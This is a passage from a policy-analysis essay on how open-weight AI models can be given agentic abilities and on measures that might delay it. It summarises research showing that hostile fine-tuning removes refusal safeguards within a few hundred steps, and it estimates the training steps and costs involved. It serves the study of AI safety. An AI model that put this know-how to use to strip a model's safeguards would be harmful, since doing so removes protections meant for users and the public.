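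An agreement among developers could extend the lag. In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Makers of open models will evidently accept some delay voluntarily, but two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. After the release, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that hadn't yet received them, at about $1,000 each.

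A wider agreement would have to include the companies that publish weights, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. The agreement would also have to restrict more than agentic training. If every developer stopped agentic training tomorrow but kept publishing strong reasoners, outsiders could still use existing open agents as teachers, though only up to about those agents' level. Ai2's teacher runs on eight H100s, or on two in a compressed form. Withholding the weights of strong reasoners would cause a much longer delay, but it would give up the research and private uses that open weights allow.

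The remaining possibility is a model that resists further training. Researchers have worked on this mostly to protect a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, the best of them last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, and found at least one way to undo the safeguards in every model without much loss of general ability. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the work burdensome.

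A defence that withstands several hundred training steps would hardly slow an outsider who wanted an agent. Three passes over 5,000 trajectories, at 32 trajectories per step, take about 470 steps, so such a defence might require the outsider to do roughly twice as much training.

Training an ability out of a finished model seems to work no better. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that had learned to reason at length and then largely stopped after a later stage of training. Prompting them to reason recovered little of the loss in the worst case, but 20 updates on examples of reasoning restored nearly all of it. The experiment tested reasoning, not agentic behavior, and recovery was easier because the researchers had trained the reasoning in through a small add-on that left the original weights unchanged. Still, a developer who tried to suppress a finished agent's agentic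 habits would probably get a similar result.

Filtering pretraining data lasts longer than methods applied afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts its resistance at more than ten times theirs, citing the biology experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. They consider it an open question whether it works for dangerous abilities closely tied to useful ones. Agentic skill in software largely belongs in this last group because it is hard to separate from ordinary programming knowledge.

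The capabilities an open model can gain from further training depend on the model as well as on its defences. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss to bring out its most dangerous abilities. They concluded that it was still less capable than the company's closed o3 and did not substantially advance what open models could already do.

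A further obstacle to making models resist agentic training is that many honest users want this training, whereas few want the kind that removes refusals. Teaching a model to use tools, follow a company's procedures and work through a task in steps is one of the most common reasons for fine-tuning an open model, so a defence that blocked it would make the model much less useful to the people it was released for. Even if someone built a defence as durable as the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which held for 10,000 steps, an outsider could run that many steps for only about $15,000 at Ai2's rates for a model with 32 billion parameters.
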